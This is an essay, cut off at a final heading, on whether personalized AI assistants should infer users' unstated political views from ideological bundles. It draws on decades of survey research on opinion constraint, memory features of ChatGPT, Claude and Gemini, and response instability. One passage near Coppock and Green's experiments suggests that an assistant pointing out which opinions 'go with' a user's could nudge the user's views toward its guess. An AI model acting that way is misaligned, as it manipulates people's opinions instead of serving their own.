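# Should Personalized AI Assume That People's Preferences Come in Ideological Bundles?

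## What a preference bundle is, and where an assistant relies on one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit many of their answers to the person asking. To do this for a political question, an assistant needs some idea of the person's views, but it usually knows only a few of them. A user may have mentioned a view on immigration but not on taxes. Opinions on such subjects tend to go together. In the United States, people who want stricter gun laws also tend to want government to do more about health care, and people who call themselves conservative tend to reject both. A preference bundle is a set of preferences that people tend to hold together, and an assistant can use one to infer views a user hasn't stated. Whether it should depends a good deal on how strongly those preferences are correlated, which political scientists have been measuring since at least the 1960s.

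Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a letter defending gun ownership, then asks what to think of a government-run health insurance plan. The user has told the assistant nothing about health care, and the letter is the only evidence it has of the user's politics.

### Opinions, values and constraint

A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee, short answers over long ones, or one tax policy over another. An opinion is a position on a particular question, such as whether the government should run a health insurance plan. A value is a more general standard, such as liberty or equality, that a person applies to many questions. People who share a value can still hold different opinions. For example, two people who both value self-reliance can disagree about public insurance because one thinks it makes people depend on the state and the other thinks it frees them from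 depending on an employer.

The vocabulary for the links between opinions comes from political science. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes tied together by "constraint or functional interdependence". Constraint in his main sense is about prediction: how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can guess the others. His example was someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension. An observer would guess that this person is a conservative who also opposes nationalizing industries, federal aid to education and sharply progressive income taxes. Converse treated constraint as a matter of degree, so the guess might be nearly certain or barely better than a coin toss. (He also used the word for what happens when one belief changes and others have to shift to accommodate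 it, but prediction is the sense that matters for an assistant.)

An ideological bundle is a set of positions on different issues that people conventionally hold together, such as the liberal or the conservative package. Converse thought logic explained very little of why these positions go together. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower government revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once, yet he noted that American adults who favored more welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes. Some of the connections are psychological, as when a broad principle like the survival of the fittest makes many positions feel as if they follow from it.

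Most of it, on his account, is social. People in the same position in society share interests and information. A very small number of people also put ideas together into "packages", which everyone else receives as natural wholes. People can easily learn which ideas go together without ever learning why. The packages also change. By the 1960s the temperance movement looked like an obvious part of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

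If people learn bundles socially, those who pay little attention to politics may never have learned them. Converse wrote that a legislator known for cutting taxes and balancing budgets will very probably oppose expanding welfare. He thought no useful prediction was possible about the welfare views of a voter who backs that legislator out of enthusiasm for the tax cuts. He went on to measure this gap between politicians and the public, who make up most of an assistant's users.

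### Correlation, with one hundred people

Researchers often express constraint as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Here is a made-up group of one hundred people who have each answered two questions.

| | Opposes a public plan | Favors a public plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends gun ownership | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Wants stricter gun laws | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Seventy people hold a conventional pair of opinions and thirty hold a mixed pair. To get the correlation for this table, we subtract the product of the two mixed cells (15 × 15) from the product of the two conventional cells (35 × 35), then divide by the square root of the four row and column totals multiplied together. That gives 1,000 divided by 2,500, or 0.4. Because both questions split the group evenly, the correlation also equals the share of conventional pairs minus the share of mixed ones, 0.70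 − 0.30.

If every cell held 25 people, the correlation would be 0, and knowing someone's view on guns would not help in guessing their view on insurance. The correlation would be 1 if the mixed cells were empty, and the guess would always be right. At 0.4, someone who guesses "opposes the plan" for every defender of gun ownership and "favors" for everyone else gets 70 people right, instead of the 50 they would average by tossing a coin. The guess is still wrong for three in ten of the gun defenders, and an assistant can't tell from the table which ones.

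### What an assistant has to go on

The first source is the conversation, including whatever users say about who they are ("I'm a conservative", "I'm a nurse in a small town"). The second is text that users write in advance. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions as the place where users tell ChatGPT what it should know about them and how it should respond. These instructions apply to every new conversation until the user changes or removes them.

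Assistants also learn about users through memory, which accumulates with little effort from the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. When memory launched in 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved details when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on many past chats to build a picture of the user, and in June 2026 OpenAI released a more capable version, which it presented in *Dreaming*. The company distinguishes instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), stated preferences ("I'm vegetarian") and "implicit preferences", where a fact about the user shapes what is relevant. Its example of an implicit preference is that a user who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions.

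That inference is sensible, and the worked examples on the same page (underwater camera gear, a trip to Singapore, a takeout dinner) are about as harmless. Inferences about politics are less so, and the developers treat the subject with varying caution. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store users' politics or religious beliefs in memory by default. Users can allow it to remember such topics, and then see a notice each time it saves one.

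The setting covers only what goes into memory. The model can still read a letter about guns in the current conversation. An older letter stays in the chat history, which paying users can ask Claude to search, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude's memory also keeps facts about a user's job and the places in their life, which can hint at the user's politics even when they aren't political themselves.

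Google's Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature of the Gemini app, draws on the widest range of personal data. It can use email, photos, past chats, searches and YouTube history. Google has been open about how it can go wrong. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes a "tunnel vision" in which a fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. In another of his examples, Gemini suggests more concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for a brother's birthday. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, imagines a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course but doesn't care for golf and is there because their son plays.

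An assistant could make this mistake with the gun letter, which the user might have written for a father or for a debating class. As a safeguard, Google says Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive data "like your health", but it isn't entirely clear whether that would cover a guessed opinion on insurance.

All of these systems can use what a user has told them. This section is concerned with the next step, inferring what else the user probably thinks. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use the term implicit personalization for a model inferring someone's background from cues in the prompt and tailoring its answer to the inference. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, calls adjustment to inferred traits "second-order personalising". The researchers kept it out of their experiment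 by instructing the model not to speculate about participants, and they cite earlier evidence that it can lead to stereotyping.

A user looking for such an inference may not find it. ChatGPT lets people read and correct a summary of its memory and can list sources beneath an answer, but OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out and that the sources may not include every factor behind a response.

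Assumptions about what people want also enter earlier, in training. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers and use those choices to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the assistant to an "average" preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Pluralistic alignment covers several types of methods that try to make an AI system serve people whose values differ. It overlaps with personalization, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a whole population, or vice versa.

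### Three things to assume about the rest

An assistant could assume the full bundle for the user who asked about insurance. It would infer from their defense of gun ownership that they are a conservative, and so lead its answer with taxes and government control. A committed conservative may want exactly that answer, and they wouldn't have to explain their views to get it.

The inference has two steps, from defending guns to being a Republican and from being a Republican to opposing public health coverage, and each step is wrong for some people. Gun households are more common among Republicans, but the gap is smaller than the stereotype suggests. In a YouGov survey, 63% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats had at some time owned a gun or lived with someone who did. (Writing a letter in defense of guns is presumably a stronger sign than living with one.) The second step is less reliable than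 it looks. *Most Americans say government has a responsibility to ensure health care coverage* (Daniller, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,357 American adults. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 41% said the federal government is responsible for making sure everyone has coverage, rising to 60% among those with lower incomes.

That last figure still reflects a party difference. Of all lower-income adults, 77% said the government has this responsibility, so the Republicans among them were less likely than the group as a whole to say so, though most still did. Two opinions can be linked even when the conventional guess is wrong for most of the people it is applied to.

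The wording of the question matters too. Only 17% of Republicans wanted a single national insurance program run by the government, compared with 52% of Democrats. If that is what the user means by a public plan, the conventional guess looks much more accurate.

The opposite policy is to assume no links between preferences. The assistant sets the letter aside and answers as it would answer a stranger. This avoids stereotyping, and the user can always say more, but the assistant discards evidence. In the Pew survey, 90 percent of Democrats said the government is responsible for coverage, about fifty points more than Republicans. An assistant that ignores a gap of that size will guess less accurately than it could, though this doesn't settle whether it needs to guess in order to explain an insurance plan.

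A position between the two is to assume weak links that direct evidence overrides. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes an early example, Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. Grundy used stereotypes, by which Rich meant clusters of traits that a person would assume "until shown otherwise". Each trait had a rating of how confident the program should be in it. Every new user started with middle-of-the-road traits at very low confidence, so that any specific information could replace them at once.

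When a user typed in the name John, the program Grundy inferred that the user was a man, and from that a taste for suspense and fast plots, a fairly high tolerance for violence and no interest in romance. But it also recorded its reason for each inference, so it could settle conflicts when better evidence came in. Wu and Bodhwani make much the same distinction for language models. They treat a group label as weak evidence of what people in the group think, and the choices those people have actually made as stronger evidence.

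In the made-up table, the chance that the user favors a public plan is 50% before the letter and 30% after it, or odds of 3 to 7. The user then mentions that they lost their insurance along with their job and are scared by the bills. Suppose supporters of a public plan are seven times as likely as opponents to mention something like that, among gun owners as much as anyone else. The odds become 21 to 7, a 75% chance, so one remark about the subject itself has outweighed the letter. If the user says that they favor the plan, the assistant no longer needs the letter to estimate their view on it.

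This is harder to build than to describe. Rich noted that people who rely on stereotypes tend to overlook evidence against them, and Venkatachary lists a similar fault in Gemini, which may recommend a steakhouse a week after the user has said they don't usually eat steak. The calculation also assumes a correlation of 0.4 without evidence. If the correlation were 0.8, the letter would cut the chance that the user favors the plan from 50% to 10%, and assuming the full bundle would seldom be wrong. If it were 0.1, the chance would fall only to 45%, and an assistant could ignore the letter with almost no loss of accuracy.

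## How closely political opinions are linked in the public

In 1964, Converse published correlations between political opinions in the United States. For ordinary voters, most were much lower than the hypothetical correlation of 0.4 between views on guns and views on health insurance.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the American electorate that year. Both groups answered much the same questions on four domestic issues (employment, federal aid to education, federal housing and fair employment practices), three foreign ones (economic aid, military involvement abroad and isolationism) and party preference. For each pair of answers, he calculated a coefficient much like a correlation. The averages below use the coefficients' absolute values.

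| Average coefficient | Candidates for Congress | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Voters' opinions on two domestic issues were slightly less correlated than candidates' opinions on a domestic and a foreign issue. Party predicted candidates' opinions fairly well but voters' opinions hardly at all. College graduates and people who followed politics closely raised the averages for the national sample, so the correlations among everyone else were presumably even lower.

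The averages ignore signs, so they hide cases where two opinions were linked in opposite directions among politicians and voters. Liberal politicians of the 1950s wanted federal aid for schools and an active role for the country abroad, and the coefficient for that pair was 0.35 among the candidates but −0.17 among voters. Voters who wanted federal aid for schools were, if anything, slightly more isolationist. Applying the politicians' bundle to the public would have been worse than chance for this pair, and Converse remarked that assuming no connection would have come closer to reality. An assistant could make the same mistake if it learned its bundles from politicians and applied them to voters.

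Voters might have organized their opinions but lacked the vocabulary to say so. Converse thought the vocabulary would hardly matter in that case, so he relied heavily on the coefficients. In 1960 his interviewers also asked people which party was more conservative and what they meant by that. About 17% gave a fairly broad answer, such as a party's attitude to change or to the power of the federal government. Another 37% could not say what the terms meant. The rest mixed up the labels or understood them narrowly, usually as a matter of spending or saving public money. One respondent called the Republicans conservative because they were "more saving with money and our natural resources."

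Four years earlier, the same people had described the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5% of them relied on an abstract standard like the liberal-conservative scale, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged politics by what it did for farmers, workers, business or some other group, and 22.5% mentioned no policy.

These figures come from a quiet period in American politics. Later researchers found considerably higher correlations in the 1960s, when civil rights and Vietnam divided the parties' supporters more sharply. Survey answers also contain a lot of noise, which weakens every correlation. But noise alone is unlikely to explain why voters' views on schools and foreign policy were correlated in the opposite direction from politicians' views.

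### Where the bundles come from

Converse used the Shakers to show how little logic has to do with bundles. This religious community practiced plain dress, celibacy, common property and withdrawal from the world. They also prized labor-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine, which would have surprised a visitor who knew the Amish and expected the Shakers to shun machines too. Converse suspected that history contains a great many combinations of the same few positions, and that each combination seemed natural to the people who held it.

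Even when two opinions are logically connected, the connection affects what people believe only once they think about the two together. Converse described an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of several syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, who weren't told that the questions were connected. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were more consistent, apparently because the first questionnaire had brought the ideas to mind at about the same time.

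Party coalitions explain more about which opinions Americans hold together than logic does. *Constrained Citizens?* (Hare, 2021), a study of American voters from 1980 to 2016, describes how parties come to combine positions. Activists who care about one issue push the party toward a firm position on it, and they tend to adopt the party's existing positions on issues they care about less. Opponents of abortion and opponents of taxes can end up in the same party this way, and over time each group comes to hold both opinions. Parties have a lot of freedom, though not complete freedom, in which positions they combine.

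Political scientists call it conflict extension when new disputes divide people along the same lines as old ones, so that people who already disagreed about welfare now also disagree about abortion. The alternative is conflict displacement, in which a new dispute replaces the old one as the main division and changes who sides with whom, as the dispute over slavery did before the American Civil War.

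Voters can adopt a party's bundle of positions only if they know what is in it. In 1980, just 21% of the least politically sophisticated third of Hare's respondents placed the Democrats to the left of the Republicans. By 2016, after the parties had spent decades moving apart, 62% did. Nearly all the growth in constraint that Hare measured was among people who could place the parties correctly. Britain offers a rough test of what happens when parties converge. Its main parties moved closer together from the 1990s, and according to research that Hare cites, British voters then matched their parties less closely too. This suggests that voters are at least partly following politicians.

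Group loyalty can also link people's opinions, but only on issues where the group's message reaches them. Converse described a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood with the working man against the rich, and he was a working man. Yet when asked whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he firmly said yes. Converse was fairly sure that the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists think. An assistant that learns a user belongs to a union would then have decent evidence of the user's views on labor law, but much weaker evidence of their views on issues the union doesn't discuss.

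General values may also hold a bundle together, as Converse allowed. Hare found that two values, economic equality and traditional morality, together explained slightly more of people's overall left-right position than their party did. This is evidence against the idea that voters simply copy their opinions from their party, but it doesn't rule that idea out, because people can also pick up their values, or at least their answers to questions about values, from the party they support.

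### What has changed since the 1970s

If politicians supply the bundles, then fifty years of polarization among American politicians should have tightened the links between voters' opinions. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) describes two ways voters might respond to this polarization. They might change how they combine opinions, so that views on abortion line up with views on taxes. Or they might keep their opinions but choose the party that fits them better, because the parties have become easier to tell apart, a process called partisan sorting.

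"Partisans without Constraint" used the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys of voters, to measure how opinions on 47 issues correlated with party and with each other from 1972 to 2004, in each year with the necessary data. The average correlation between an issue and party was 0.17, and it rose by 0.05 a decade. The paper states at one point that party predicts 17% of opinions, but a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variation. Moral issues such as abortion and gay rights changed most. Their correlation with party was close to zero in the early 1970s and rose by 0.08 a decade.

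The average correlation between two issues was 0.15 and rose by only 0.02 a decade. Pairs from the same domain, such as two economic issues, had an average correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.12 for pairs from different domains. Correlations rose equally slowly for both kinds of pairs. Even among the seven issues that had become most partisan, correlations grew little.

Simple arithmetic supports the sorting explanation. If two opinions are linked only through party, and each correlates with party at 0.17, their correlation with each other is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.03. If both party correlations rise to 0.22, as the trend implies over ten years, the correlation between the opinions rises to about 0.05. Baldassarri and Gelman found the same increase of 0.02, so better sorting by party could account for all of it, provided that the other connections between issues stayed the same.

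Because political opinions are only loosely linked, few people hold every position in an ideological bundle. In 2004, 40% of respondents called themselves Republicans or leaned that way, but only 6% of respondents were Republicans who also called themselves conservative, opposed abortion at least in part, and took conservative positions on both affirmative action and health insurance. So 85% of Republicans departed from the conservative bundle on at least one point, and almost 90% of Democrats departed from the equivalent liberal one. The links between opinions strengthened faster among people interested in politics and among the richest third of the population, while the poorest third changed much less.

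Hare drew a stronger conclusion from the same series of surveys, extended to 2016. His statistical model gives each of 24,059 respondents a left-right score, a single number that summarizes their positions on many issues. It also estimates how closely each issue follows that score and lets the estimate change from one survey to the next. Of fifteen items, none became less connected to the score, and several became much more so. Abortion had almost no connection to the score in the 1980s, but by 2016 it was about as closely connected as defense spending. Health insurance, gun control and the environment also became more closely connected, while economic issues remained so, as conflict extension predicts.

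The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because some of the largest changes came after Baldassarri and Gelman's data end. Much of the movement on health insurance happened between 2008 and 2012, while Congress was fighting over Obama's health care law, and immigration became part of the common dimension between 2012 and 2016. Also, one of Hare's fifteen items is the label people choose for themselves, so part of the structure in his model is a link between opinions and labels rather than among opinions.

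They also measure different things. If any two of thirty questions correlate at 0.2, a score based on fifteen of them will correlate at about 0.8 with a score based on the other fifteen. Judged by those scores, the public looks well organized. But a single answer is still a poor guide to any other single answer, and an assistant that has read one letter about guns has only a single answer to work from.

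Most analyses with data through 2020 support Hare's view. Abramowitz, in *Peak Polarization?*, finds that a single liberal-conservative dimension largely explains ordinary Americans' policy preferences in the 2020 election survey. *A Broken Egg of US Political Beliefs* draws networks of people's answers on five prominent issues, a method that doesn't assume an underlying dimension. The networks are largely unstructured in 2000 but fully structured and polarized in 2020. According to the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy found that people's opinions increasingly line up with one another as well as with their party. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, had already found more ideological structure in surveys from the 2010s than in ones from the 1990s and 1970s.

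American opinions seem likely to be more closely linked than they were in 2004, though it is harder to say by how much. At the pace Baldassarri and Gelman found, the average correlation between two issues would have reached only a little over 0.2 by 2020. The newer studies imply a faster increase, at least for the issues politicians fight about most, but five prominent issues are not a fair sample of everything a user might ask about.

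Researchers also disagree about whose opinions have become more consistent. Hare found increases among people at every level of political sophistication. On several issues, the least sophisticated third in 2016 were about as consistent as the most sophisticated third in the 1980s and 1990s. But a study by Caitlin Jewitt and Paul Goren, cited in Coppock and Green's *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2020), found increases only among the most interested and active people.

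The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe's more basic objection is that people who answer surveys have become less representative. If surveys increasingly reach people who follow politics closely, constraint will seem to rise even if nobody's opinions change. Hare's comparison of three levels of sophistication doesn't fully answer this, because he divided respondents into thirds within each year. If the whole sample became more politically engaged, the bottom third would have become more engaged too.

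### Do left-right outlooks run deeper than this?

Some psychologists think that correlations between policy answers are the wrong test of ideology. John Jost and colleagues argue that left-right orientations appear throughout people's public and private lives, and that most people's preferences make sense in left-right terms whether or not they realize it. They attribute the differences to temperament and psychological needs. John Hibbing and colleagues go further and suggest that the division is universal and probably has a genetic basis. Peter Gries argues that the public appears to lack ideology because of poor measurement. With better measures, he argues, liberal-conservative ideology is stable over time and shapes a wide range of attitudes.

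Donald Kinder and Kalmoe reply that Converse's description still fits. They reexamined his evidence along with decades of newer surveys and concluded that only a politically sophisticated minority holds opinions that follow the liberal-conservative pattern. Kalmoe puts that minority at 20 to 30% of voters. Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney estimated 20 to 40% using a different method.

Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) argue in *A Political Spectrograph* that each side of this dispute concludes too much from its evidence. A person's place on the left-right scale may predict their opinions without having caused them, and a person whose opinions don't fit the scale may still have principles that are neither liberal nor conservative. Sabin-Miller and colleagues suggest that most people treat the scale as a language that politicians invented and the public has learned to speak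 with growing fluency. In their survey of 508 Americans, respondents largely agreed on how liberal or conservative political statements were, even when they disliked the statements, and cues about who was speaking made little difference.

That result helps explain how both camps can find support. People can know that a statement is conservative and that they lean conservative, and still disagree with it. Predicting a user's opinions depends on whether they hold the usual liberal or conservative set of opinions, rather than whether they can identify it. Americans' ability to identify these sets may have grown faster than their tendency to hold them.

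Researchers can also test the idea of a deep-seated left-right outlook in other countries. If temperament links economic conservatism to cultural conservatism, the two should go together nearly everywhere.

### Other countries, other bundles

Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto analyzed surveys from nearly 100 countries, collected between 1989 and 2014. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026) reports that a clear left-right structure in public opinion was fairly rare in their results. Economic and cultural views formed two separate dimensions, which were often negatively correlated. Where the correlation is negative, people with traditional views on family and religion are more likely than others to want the state to redistribute income. An assistant that applied the American bundle there would make the mistake Converse warned about,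 and would predict people's views less accurately than if it had assumed no connection.

Politicians link economic and social opinions more closely than their voters do. In the Netherlands in the 1970s, the opinions of members of parliament fit a single scale from progressive to conservative, while the public's fell along two, one for economic equality and one for personal freedom versus tradition. Research on Britain in the 1990s also found two independent dimensions among voters. A more recent study of Western Europe found three to five, depending on the country.

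Mongrain and Walgrave's own evidence comes from Belgium, where people completed an online voting guide more than six million times before the elections of June 2024. Its twelve versions asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Belgium must leave NATO", then showed them which parties they agreed with most. In the two most popular versions, the average correlation between two statements, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, was 0.15 among Dutch speakers and 0.16 among French speakers. Only 4% of pairs reached 0.4. Users of such guides tend to know more about politics than the average voter, so the correlations may be even lower among Belgians as a whole.

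The coefficient estimates the link between people's underlying attitudes rather than their yes-or-no answers, so it is higher than an ordinary correlation. If the public splits evenly on each of two statements, a coefficient of 0.15 means that someone who guesses a person's answer to one statement from their answer to the other will be right about 55 times out of 100.

Belgium's party leaders filled in the same questionnaires, and their average correlations were 0.34 and 0.42. These look similar to the figures for Converse's candidates, but I would not rely on the comparison, since there were only seven Dutch-speaking leaders and six French-speaking ones.

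In groups that small, ordinary correlations average about a third in size even when everyone answers at random. Pairs of statements that were correlated among the leaders also tended to be correlated among the public, only more weakly, which is better evidence that the leaders' opinions have a real structure.

Opinions were loosely linked in general, but immigration was an exception. In nine of the twelve versions, Belgians' views on mosques, integration tests and asylum predicted one another better than views in any other area did. Links were also much stronger, close to the leaders' level, between statements that users had marked as especially important to them. Few users marked any, and giving extra weight to those who did made no difference in the fuller models. Still, the stronger links are a reasonable hint that a strongly held opinion is a better guide to a person's other strong opinions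 than a casual answer is.

### When one opinion changes

All of this evidence concerns opinions at one moment. Converse also used "constraint" to mean that a change in one belief shifts the rest, but he had no direct evidence on whether this happens. Coppock and Green set out to gather it.

In their largest experiment, people read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces made libertarian arguments about transport funding, a flat tax, health care for veterans and the regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic. Two of the three samples came from online panels of the general public. The third was 2,181 people from the mailing lists of political and financial professionals, including congressional staff and journalists.

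The pieces persuaded people on the topics they covered. Of 48 effects on the targeted opinions, 39 were statistically significant. Of 144 effects on other topics, only 9 were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Pooled over the three samples, the average effect on other topics was 1.4% of the effect on the targeted one. For example, people who came to distrust government spending on trains did not become more skeptical of government hospitals for veterans.

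This result doesn't settle whether changing someone's opinion on one topic also changes their opinions on others. In the two public samples, opinions on different topics were barely correlated to begin with (0.06 and 0.00), so little spillover would be expected. The professionals' opinions did correlate across topics (0.22), but the spillover estimate for them was so imprecise that the data are still consistent with a spillover of 22%, the size that would match this correlation.

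A second experiment tested opinions that were more closely linked. Coppock and Green asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and told half the respondents that the employers had deeply held religious convictions. This detail raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It did not raise support for excusing officials from issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples, banning same-sex marriage or allowing prayer in public schools, although answers to all these questions had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. In a larger replication, the only significant change on the related questions was a decrease in support.

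Changing people's minds on one issue does sometimes change their opinions on a related one. Coppock and Green mention a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's opinions on gay rights. For more distant subjects, though, a user who has changed their mind about one policy has probably not changed their mind about the rest, so an assistant that updated its whole picture of the user would probably be assuming changes that hadn't happened.

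If the professionals don't carry a new conclusion from one issue to the next, how did their opinions come to fit together? One possible answer is that other people point out their inconsistencies. Coppock and Green tested this on people who wanted smaller government in general but more federal spending on education. They pointed out the inconsistency to half of these people, then asked everyone about five other areas of spending. Those who got the reminder supported spending less, by about 0.17 in one sample and 0.15 in another, on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything). Politicians constantly hear such reminders from party leaders, interest groups and commentators, while most voters almost never do. An assistant that told users which opinions usually go with theirs might have a similar effect, moving their opinions closer to what it had guessed.

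## How much of the looseness is noise and how much is stable personal opinion

A survey can show a weak link between two opinions because people hold firm views that fit neither party's bundle, as with a gun owner who has wanted public health insurance for twenty years. The link can also look weak because people answer partly at random, even if their real opinions are closely linked.

An assistant with a memory should treat stable opinions and noise differently. Suppose a user says in March that they favor a public insurance plan. If that is a settled opinion, the assistant should remember it, since it may never be able to infer it from the user's other opinions. If the user would have said the opposite on another day, remembering the answer will mislead the assistant every time the subject comes up.

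An idiosyncratic opinion is a stable opinion that a person's other opinions don't predict. Response instability is variation in a person's answers to the same question, whether because the question is a poor measure, the person has no settled opinion, or they have changed their mind. To distinguish the two, researchers ask the same people the same question twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the question's test-retest reliability.

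People's answers to political questions are often unstable. In January 1980 and again in June, interviewers asked the same Americans how hard the country should try to get along with Russia and whether government should cut its services. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

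### The case for blaming the questions

Converse thought that many people had no real opinion on such issues and politely picked an answer almost at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed vague survey questions and answer options. Someone with a steady view of health insurance might choose 3 on a seven-point scale one year and 5 the next, because nobody has told them what a 3 means. Achen estimated how much vagueness there was, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and concluded that this vagueness explained nearly all of the inconsistency.

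The argument rests on a simple model:

observed answer = true opinion + error

A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true opinions. If true opinions and errors vary equally, the reliability is 0.5. As long as nobody's opinion changes and the errors are independent, test-retest reliability will also be 0.5.

Error weakens the correlation between different opinions too:

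observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Suppose the true correlation between views on guns and views on insurance is 0.4, and both questions have a reliability of 0.5. The survey will then show a correlation of 0.2, close to what surveys of Americans usually find. Taking that figure at face value would understate the link between the two opinions by half.

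Averaging answers to several questions about the same opinion reduces the noise. The true opinion stays in the average while independent errors partly cancel, so with K questions the variance of the error falls to 1/K. If a single question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of K questions has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1/K), which is 0.8 for four questions, 0.9 for nine and 0.96 for twenty-five.

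In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder applied this method to American surveys and found that averages across many questions were far more stable than single answers. An average across 25 economic questions was about as stable as party identification, which usually has a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 from one survey to the next. They concluded that most people hold stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy.

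In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) later analyzed the same 25 questions, which the same people answered in 1992 and 1996. Combining the questions raised the correlation between the two years from 0.35 for a single question to 0.71 for all 25, averaged over five groups of respondents divided by political knowledge.

But 25 economic questions don't all measure the same opinion. Averaging the answers into a left-right score for economics reduces the effect of noise, but it also reduces the effect of views that differ from the rest, such as support for a public insurance plan from someone who is conservative on most economic issues. A stable score is good evidence that people have a general economic outlook, but an assistant can't use it to determine whether a particular user's opinion on insurance will last.

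### Who changes their answers

If vague questions make people's answers unstable, the instability should affect everyone, but if the cause is that many people have no settled opinion, it should be concentrated among those who know little about politics. Earlier researchers compared people with high and low scores on general political knowledge and found mixed results, often with only modest differences.

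Freeder and colleagues argue that these researchers measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Someone can know many facts about government without knowing which positions go with which party. Freeder and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, which interviewed the same people in 1972 and 1976. Respondents gave their views on higher taxes for the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minorities, and said where the presidential candidates stood on each. Freeder and colleagues counted respondents as knowing the candidates' positions on an issue only if they put the Democrat to the left of the Republican in both years, which ruled out many lucky guesses.

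They then averaged each person's four answers to reduce measurement error. The averages for 1972 and 1976 correlated at 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and at 0.36 among people who placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made much less difference, with correlations of 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable fifth.

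Only 8% of respondents placed the candidates correctly on everything, so the figure of 0.88 comes from very few people. But the pattern holds across six such scales from American and British surveys, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.34.

Averaging more questions hardly helped for people who couldn't place the candidates, though it should have brought out any settled opinions behind the vague wording. Even with all 25 economic questions, the correlation reached only 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth, against 0.86 in the most knowledgeable. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they could place the candidates or parties on it, which differences between careful and careless respondents can't explain.

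People who knew their party's position on an issue and agreed with it gave fairly stable answers, but those who knew it and disagreed often changed theirs. On some issues, including abortion, marijuana and school busing, people's answers stayed stable even when they disagreed with their party. The estimate that 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views counts only people who know their party's position on an issue and share it.

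That would be awkward for an assistant. Opinions that depart from the user's party are the most useful to remember, because the assistant wouldn't have guessed them, but they would also be the least likely to last.

The result probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers used noisy answers from the first survey to sort people into those who agreed with their party and those who disagreed. Suppose 80 of 100 Republicans really agree with their party on an issue, and everyone has a 15% chance of answering on the wrong side. In the first survey, about 12 of the 80 will appear to disagree, along with 17 of the 20 who really do. So 12 of the 29 apparent dissenters really agree with the party, and most of them will appear to change their minds in the next survey. Only 3 of the 71 people who appear to agree really disagree.

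Freeder and colleagues don't say which comes first, knowing where the parties stand or having a stable opinion. Some people care about an issue and so find out what the parties think of it, while others adopt whatever their party thinks. Most of the data also come from the 1970s to the 1990s. Hare found that more Americans can now tell the parties apart, and Freeder and colleagues expect this to have made opinions more stable.

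### Why one person gives two answers

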